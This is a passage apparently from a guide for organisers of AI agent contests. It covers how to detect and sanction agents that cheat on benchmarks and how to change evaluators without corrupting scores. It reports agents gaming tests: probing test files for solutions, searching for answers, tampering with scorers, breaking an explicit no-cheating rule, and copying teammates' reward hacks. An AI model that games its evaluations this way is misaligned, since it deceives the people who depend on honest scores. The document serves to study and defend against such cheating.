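| Model | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, milder rule | Dreadnode, stricter rule | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
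| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

Even with the stricter rule, eight of Dreadnode's 22 models had at least one pass with signs of cheating. In seven runs, the agent referred to the rule and then broke it. Web searches for answers fell from 161 runs to 25, but agents probed the test's own files and systems in 15 runs without a rule, 29 with the milder one and 20 with the stricter one. The stricter rule named the files that held the solution, which may have told some agents where to look, though the researchers didn't test this. Removing those files is safer than forbidding agents to open them.

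The evidence that prohibiting cheating backfires is weak. Kouremetis (2026), in the blog version of *Every Model Cheats*, says that four models cheated more when told not to, but the full paper treats the increases as indistinguishable from chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from one pass with signs of cheating to two. The largest increase was for Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 puzzles with no rule against it, 16 with the milder of two rules, and none with the stricter one. However, its sessions with the milder rule were unusually long, and the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each model had only one run per puzzle and condition, so prohibitions could still have backfired for one or two models.

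### Do the newest models cheat less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its cheating benchmark gives an average cheating rate for each of 20 models across 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios include chances to tamper with the scorer, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

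GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, respectively.

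These results show large differences between developers, but they don't compare old models with new ones. The July figures for older models don't allow that comparison either, because they come from hacking puzzles, while Gray Swan uses what it calls ordinary tasks. Small differences depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. For example, an agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. A contest that includes GPT-6.2 Astra may well see less cheating, but its organiser still has to review the runs, especially if other entrants use models with cheating rates above 50%.

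### Choosing a sanction

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers confirm that it cheated on six of the 60. If it could have solved three of those six honestly, its true score would be 57.

| Sanction | Resulting score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each cheated task | 54 | It costs nothing on tasks the agent would have failed anyway |
| Rerun the six tasks with the loophole closed | About 57 | The agent loses nothing by having cheated |
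| Leave the six tasks out of its average | 57.4 (54 of 94) | Cheating can remove an agent's hardest tasks |
| Disqualification | None | It is very harsh for a few stray runs |
| Publish a separate solve rate | 60 passed, 54 solved | Someone still has to decide which number wins |

Leaving cheated tasks out of the score is the easiest rule to abuse, even though it looks neutral. An agent that honestly solved 54 tasks and cheated on the other 46 would score 100%. CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when violations are rare, which is reasonable for estimating ability but dangerous when there is a prize. When violations are common, it suggests using a model judge to mark them as failures automatically.

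A zero is a sensible default for a contest, but it may not deter a team that expects to fail. Let d be the chance that reviewers catch a cheat, and q the chance that the agent would solve the task honestly. If an undetected cheat always earns the full mark, cheating pays whenever 1 − d is greater than q. Deducting c marks for each confirmed cheat, on top of the zero, removes the incentive if

c > (1 − d − q)/d

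If a task is impossible and reviewers catch 90% of cheats, a deduction of just over a ninth of a mark is enough to make cheating lower an agent's expected score. If they catch only half, the deduction must exceed a full mark. Deductions also make a false accusation more harmful, so reviewers should apply them only when cheating is confirmed.

Disqualifying entrants for a single violation would leave many contests with few or no competitors. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule against cheating, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. An agent that cheats in 1% of its runs is almost certain to cheat at least once in 500 runs, even if its team never wanted it to. It makes more sense to reserve disqualification for teams that cheat deliberately, tamper with the records or attack other systems.

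*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an organiser can remove only the part of an entry that cheating may have contaminated. The study gave five AI models 24 hours to improve a small agent by retraining its language model, rewriting its harness or both. An auditing agent then checked each run's tool calls, file access, network logs and sources of training data. It could return four verdicts: confirmed, blocked, not found and insufficient evidence. Only "confirmed" counted as a violation, and people reviewed everything the auditing agent flagged.

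The audit confirmed violations in 22 of 75 runs. In all 22, the AI researcher had obtained prohibited data, and in six it had also used that data for training. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.3 accounted for 20 of the 22 runs and Claude Opus 5 for two, while GPT-6 Astra had none. For each violation, Xiao and colleagues scored the final harness with the original model instead of the trained one. They found no answers or task-specific code in the harnesses, so they considered the harness gains legitimate.

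| Researcher model | Score under this rule | Score if violations also forfeit the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.93 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.40 | 7.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.24 | 8.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.19 | 21.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.23 | 31.23 |

The order is the same under both rules, which makes the ranking more convincing. But a harness can benefit from prohibited data without containing any of it, for instance if the data show which kinds of tool the test requires. The rule is also a weak deterrent, because it has no effect on an entry that keeps the original model. GPT-6 Astra kept the original model in all six of its runs on the two coding benchmarks. It hadn't cheated, but the rule wouldn't have changed its scores there if it had. The rule is good for estimating legitimate improvement, but a contest with prizes would need a further penalty.

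In contests where agents can see one another's work, penalizing a cheat isn't enough to keep others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

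An evolutionary search should therefore remove a cheating program from the archive, not just give it a low score, and check its descendants for the same exploit. In a tournament where entrants share code, the organiser should withhold the program from other entrants until the contest ends. Closing the loophole matters more than either step, because agents can also find it on their own.

### Appeals and corrections

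Anyone accused of cheating should be told which rule they allegedly broke and given the numbers of the relevant messages and enough of the log to check the context. An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and doesn't know which entrant is involved. If the facts remain unclear (*CoEvoBench*'s "insufficient evidence"), the organiser can rerun the task with closer monitoring or let the score stand. The organiser should award prizes only after the deadline for appeals.

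A successful appeal may reveal a problem with the rule as well as the verdict. If reviewers wrongly penalised one agent for downloading source code, they should check every other entrant's results for the same mistake, including those of teams that didn't appeal. When reviewers discover a new way of cheating, they should also search every entrant's transcripts for it, because searching only the accused entrant's would leave identical cheating by others unpunished.

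Reviewers can use old transcripts to check for cheating after results are published. SWE-bench publishes logs of leaderboard submissions, and according to CAISI this let outsiders reassess past results after someone discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's version history. When a contest can't publish all its transcripts, it can release those for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest of the test hidden.

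Many published scores haven't had such a check. Kouremetis and colleagues found that four developers in their study evaluate hacking ability, and none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic had called Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, that model passed 20 of 23 puzzles, with signs of cheating in five. Anthropic may still be right about the benchmark, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to show it.

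When a result changes, the organiser should publish a correction where people will see it, giving the old score, the new score, the date and the reason. Gray Swan's tracker has a procedure for reporting errors and a public changelog. In a head-to-head contest, the correction must also cover the other entrants, because removing one agent's matches can change everyone's rating. An honest agent that lost three matches to a cheat could move up several places, and may turn out to have won.

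## Changing the evaluator while agents keep improving

Organisers have a reason to change the evaluator whenever an agent finds a new exploit or all the entrants pass a task. Agents will eventually game an evaluator that stays the same or reach its top score, but changing it means that scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

Iacob and colleagues saw a fixed evaluator fail in a search for agents that write scientific papers. When the same model reviewer judged every paper throughout the search, the final writer's 75 validation papers all passed. By comparison, conferences had accepted only half of the human papers in the data. Once every paper passes, the scores can't show which of two writers is better.

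### How much of a gain comes from the evaluator

Suppose an agent scored 60 under version 1 of an evaluator, and its successor scores 66 under version 2. The organiser then re-scores the old agent under version 2, and it gets 65. The apparent gain of 6 points splits into two parts:

66 − 60 = (65 − 60) + (66 − 65) = 5 + 1

Five of the points are evaluator drift, a change in scores caused by the evaluator rather than the agents. Only one point is improvement by the standard of version 2.

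The result may differ under the old standard. If the successor scored 63 under version 1, it would be 3 points better. If it had learned to exploit a loophole that version 2 closes, it might score 80 under version 1. The newer version is usually the better guide, but a large disagreement means the two versions reward different things, and the organiser should find out what they are.

The remaining one-point difference could also be luck, since with 400 independent tasks for each agent the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. Giving both agents the same tasks helps reduce this error. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) applies this idea to games by having a new version of an agent and the current one play the same saved opponents with the same random seeds, then averaging the differences in their results.

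Scores can drift even if the organiser changes nothing. When the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it without changing its name, and Iacob and colleagues list such updates as a weakness of their method. Organisers can check for drift with little effort by re-scoring a few dozen saved outputs before each round.

### Tests that evolve with the programs

Researchers met this problem long before language models. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks for 16 numbers, aiming for as few comparisons as possible. He scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. After a few generations, nearly all viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to show which was best. The best network used 65 comparisons.

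Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every case that the network at its location failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the best known design. Some runs with evolving tests lasted much longer, which may explain part of the gain, but the populations with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations.

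Hillis could also check a network without the parasites. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones can sort anything, and with 16 inputs there are only 65,536 such sequences. Few contests have such a complete check. Without one, competitive coevolution, in which tests and solutions evolve against each other, can go wrong unnoticed.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes three common failures. In cycling, the populations keep returning to old strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each step can still look like an improvement, as *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) points out. In overspecialisation, solutions beat their current opponents but do badly against others. In disengagement, one side gets so far ahead that it wins every time. All members of the same side then have the same score, so selection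 can't favour the better ones.

The sorting contest would suffer from disengagement if the test lists evolved to be so long that no program could finish in time. One remedy is to stop rewarding tests for being as hard as possible. If x is the share of programs that a test defeats, its reward can be

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, harder tests always earn more. When v is 0.5, a test that defeats half the programs earns the maximum of 1, and a test that defeats all of them earns nothing. An organiser who picks tasks by hand can follow the same principle, since a task that half the entrants pass separates them better than one that nobody passes.

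The usual remedy for cycling is an archive of past opponents. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. Programs evolved against a single opponent together beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. The researchers then evolved each new program against all previous champions. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written programs not used in the search. A growing archive also makes the evaluator more stable, because each new champion is a smaller share of the opponents.

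Someone still has to check that later champions are better than earlier ones. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes the dominance tournament, which keeps a list of champions and adds a new champion only if it beats every champion already on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, the list would stop at two. If rock came first, paper would join because it beats rock, but scissors would not because it loses to rock. Each comparison in the study took 288 games, with 144 starting positions played from each side.

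According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), earlier experiments in competitive coevolution had shown no evidence of long-term overall progress. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) recommends combining archives with an objective outside measure, such as a fixed set of reference strategies in poker.

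### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues built, uses an outside measure to decide when the evaluator may change. Each entry in its archive contains an agent that does a task, such as writing papers, an evaluator for that task, such as a paper reviewer, and an agent that edits the code of both. The search then works as follows:

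1. **Freeze:** one evaluator scores all the agents' work for a whole period and can't change during it.
2. **Test challengers:** the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor set. For paper reviewers, its labels are real decisions to accept or reject human papers.
3. **Replace:** at the end of the period, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of its anchor score takes over. The estimate is the 5th percentile that the search also uses to choose agents. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
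4. **Delete:** every score carries a record of the evaluators that affected it. After a replacement, the search deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator, but keeps the agents' outputs and any scores from fixed tests.
5. **Re-score when needed:** the new evaluator scores an old agent's saved outputs only if the search returns to that agent.

The periods double in length to limit how many scores the search must redo. If the evaluator changes after 100, 200, 400 and 800 results, and the search redoes every earlier score each time, it redoes at most 1,500 scores in total. Changing the evaluator after every 100 results could require redoing 3,600 scores over the same 800 results.

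Deleting the old scores when the evaluator is replaced keeps the search from comparing a 60 under one evaluator with a 66 under another. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely moved after a replacement (the correlation stayed at 0.90 or more), so the new evaluator had little influence.

However, deletion doesn't make scores from different periods comparable. The paper writers had no fixed test of their own, so Iacob and colleagues could only name the best writer in each period. They then compared these writers using a fixed panel of reviewers.

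### What the 2-eta bound guarantees

Let Q(e) be the exact anchor score of evaluator e, and suppose that every estimate of an anchor score is within η (eta) of the exact value. If the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The bound includes a factor of 2 because both estimates can be wrong. Suppose η is 3 points. The current evaluator has an exact score of 80 and an estimate of 77, while a challenger has an exact score of 75 and an estimate of 78. The challenger replaces the current evaluator even though its exact score is 5 points lower, which is within the 6-point drop the bound allows. If the search tests every candidate on all the anchor cases and compares exact scores, η is zero and each replacement must raise the anchor score.

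So the bound limits how much worse a new evaluator can be, but doesn't guarantee that it will be better. If the search makes fresh estimates at each replacement, the losses can add up to as much as 10η after five replacements. The bound also holds only for a given η, which may be large when each evaluator has few test results. In these experiments, an evaluator needed only five anchor results to be eligible.

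Even an exact anchor score describes only the anchor cases. If a reviewer judges 80 of 100 anchor papers correctly, its score of 80% estimates its accuracy on similar papers with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and it could be much less accurate on a different kind of paper. The bound also doesn't show whether the agents improve.

### Results on coding tasks

On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the coding agent and compared the result with a search that used a fixed evaluator. The new method's best agent passed 23 of the held-out tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for the fixed-evaluator search, but there were only 28 such tasks. With more reasoning effort, the lead was two tasks at the medium setting and one at the high setting. On Polyglot, the scores were 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%).

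These scores are the most independent evidence in the study because they came from software tests, not a judge. All of them favour the new method, but the leads are small enough to be luck, and each kind of search was run only once on each benchmark.

The reviewer's verdicts are also unlikely to have produced the DeepSWE gain. The search used eight reviewers in turn, and the first seven accepted nearly every patch. The six of those with published figures accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it was introduced after the search had produced its best coding agent, and it accepted only 35% of passing patches.

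Evolving a reviewer may also have helped because the reviewer and the coder shared code. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected the shared parts, so work on one could improve the other.

### When the judges are also models

The results for paper writing look much stronger. Four model reviewers each judged 100 papers by each writer, and the average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% with the fixed-evaluator search to 40.5% with the new method. The writer with 40.5% took about five times as much computation to find, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% at nearly the same cost as the baseline. These are the percentages of papers accepted:

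| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Co-evolved writer, similar cost | Co-evolved writer, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-written prompt from Sakana AI | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| An earlier evolved reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| The fixed-evaluator search's reviewer | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| The new method's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The gain persists without the new method's own reviewer, with averages of 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%. But all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, as did the writers, so they may share a bias toward certain kinds of text. The reviewers' standards also varied widely, with acceptance rates from 5% to 86% for the same writer's papers. No human experts judged the papers. The results are good evidence that the new writers are better at getting papers accepted by GPT-5.5 reviewers, but weaker evidence that their papers are better science.

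In the experiment on mathematical proofs, the method's own grader did change which prover scored higher. Three graders marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems, each out of 7 points. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33, and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the best evolved prover, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, in 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

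*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) studies a related problem in agents that evolve together with a library of reusable skills. An agent and its library can score highly together, yet the agent becomes sensitive to changes in the library. An agent could depend on its evaluator's preferences in the same way. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed benchmarks, matches against past versions, and evaluators that played no part in the evolution. A held-out evaluator should also use a different underlying model, and people should judge at least a sample of the work.

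### Making a reviewer less lenient towards AI writing

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this kind of leniency, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that a reviewer had accepted before being replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from its accuracy on human papers that conferences had accepted, a quarter from its accuracy on those that conferences had rejected, and a quarter from the share of the collected AI papers it rejected.

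The search then chose a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the co-evolved writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the previous reviewer. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it rejected 19 of the 50 human papers that conferences had accepted, while the previous reviewer rejected 12.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody established that they were. The method also counts each acceptance of an AI paper by the old reviewer as a mistake, although some of those papers may have deserved to pass. An organiser who borrows this method should first have people check a sample of the accepted work, or use a task with software tests and include only work that fails them.

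### Narrow and learned anchor sets

The leniency towards AI papers shows the risk of a narrow anchor set. The set contained only human papers, so a reviewer could score well on it and still judge AI papers, its real work, poorly. The DeepSWE anchor set was better matched because models had written both the accepted and the rejected patches, and the rejected ones were close to correct, passing 91% of their tests on average.

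An anchor set labeled by a model has a different problem, which is that the labels can be biased. Suppose a model labels 100 sorting programs as clear or unclear, and it favors programs with long comments. Judge A agrees with people on 85 programs and with the model on 75. Judge B agrees with people on 75 and with the model on 85. The search would replace A with B and record a gain of 10 points, even though B agrees with people on 10 fewer programs. The 2-eta bound would still hold exactly, because it covers agreement with the labels, not whether they are right.

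Adding past winners to the anchor set doesn't solve this unless someone labels them independently. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator revised on work it selected earlier can reinforce its own blind spots. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots. People should also label some rejected work, because good work that the evaluator rejects never appears among the winners.

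An anchor set becomes less reliable with repeated use, just as a set of tasks does. The organiser should therefore keep a second anchor set that is never used to develop or choose a replacement evaluator, and use it to check whether the evaluator has improved.

### Announcing, versioning and re-scoring

A search can delete old scores whenever it likes, but entrants in a contest have planned around them. An organiser can change the evaluator in six steps:

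1. **Say in advance when changes can happen.** The best time is between rounds. If a serious exploit forces a change during a round, the organiser should re-score everyone and return any attempts that entrants spent under the old rules.
2. **Number every version.** A new number is needed for any change that could affect a score, including changes to tasks, scoring code, time limits, weights, or a judge's model and instructions. The version should appear beside every score.
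3. **Test the new version before adopting it.** It should do better on the anchor set, which should include recent work, and its errors shouldn't fall more heavily on one kind of agent. If the two versions do equally well, the old one should stay.
4. **Score old and new agents under both versions.** Saved outputs are enough if only the scoring has changed. If the tasks, tools or time limits have changed, the agents have to run again. An organiser who can't afford to re-score everyone can start with the leaders, the previous winner and a few agents from lower down.
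5. **Keep the versions apart.** The new leaderboard should contain only scores from the new version, with a separate list for agents that haven't been re-scored. Adding the average change to old scores isn't a safe substitute. If one agent gains 5 points under the new version and another gains none, adding 2.5 to both would be wrong for each.
6. **Publish what changed and why.** For the example above, the notice would say that the old agent went from 60 to 65 because of the new evaluator, and that its successor is 1 point better under version 2. The old table, scoring code and outputs should remain available. A finished contest should normally keep its winner, because the entrants competed under the rules of that version.

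Re-scoring becomes harder with time, as providers withdraw old models and websites change. The organiser should save each entrant's outputs, final files and transcripts from the first round. Without them, it may be impossible to tell later how much of a 6-point gain came from better agents rather than the new evaluator.
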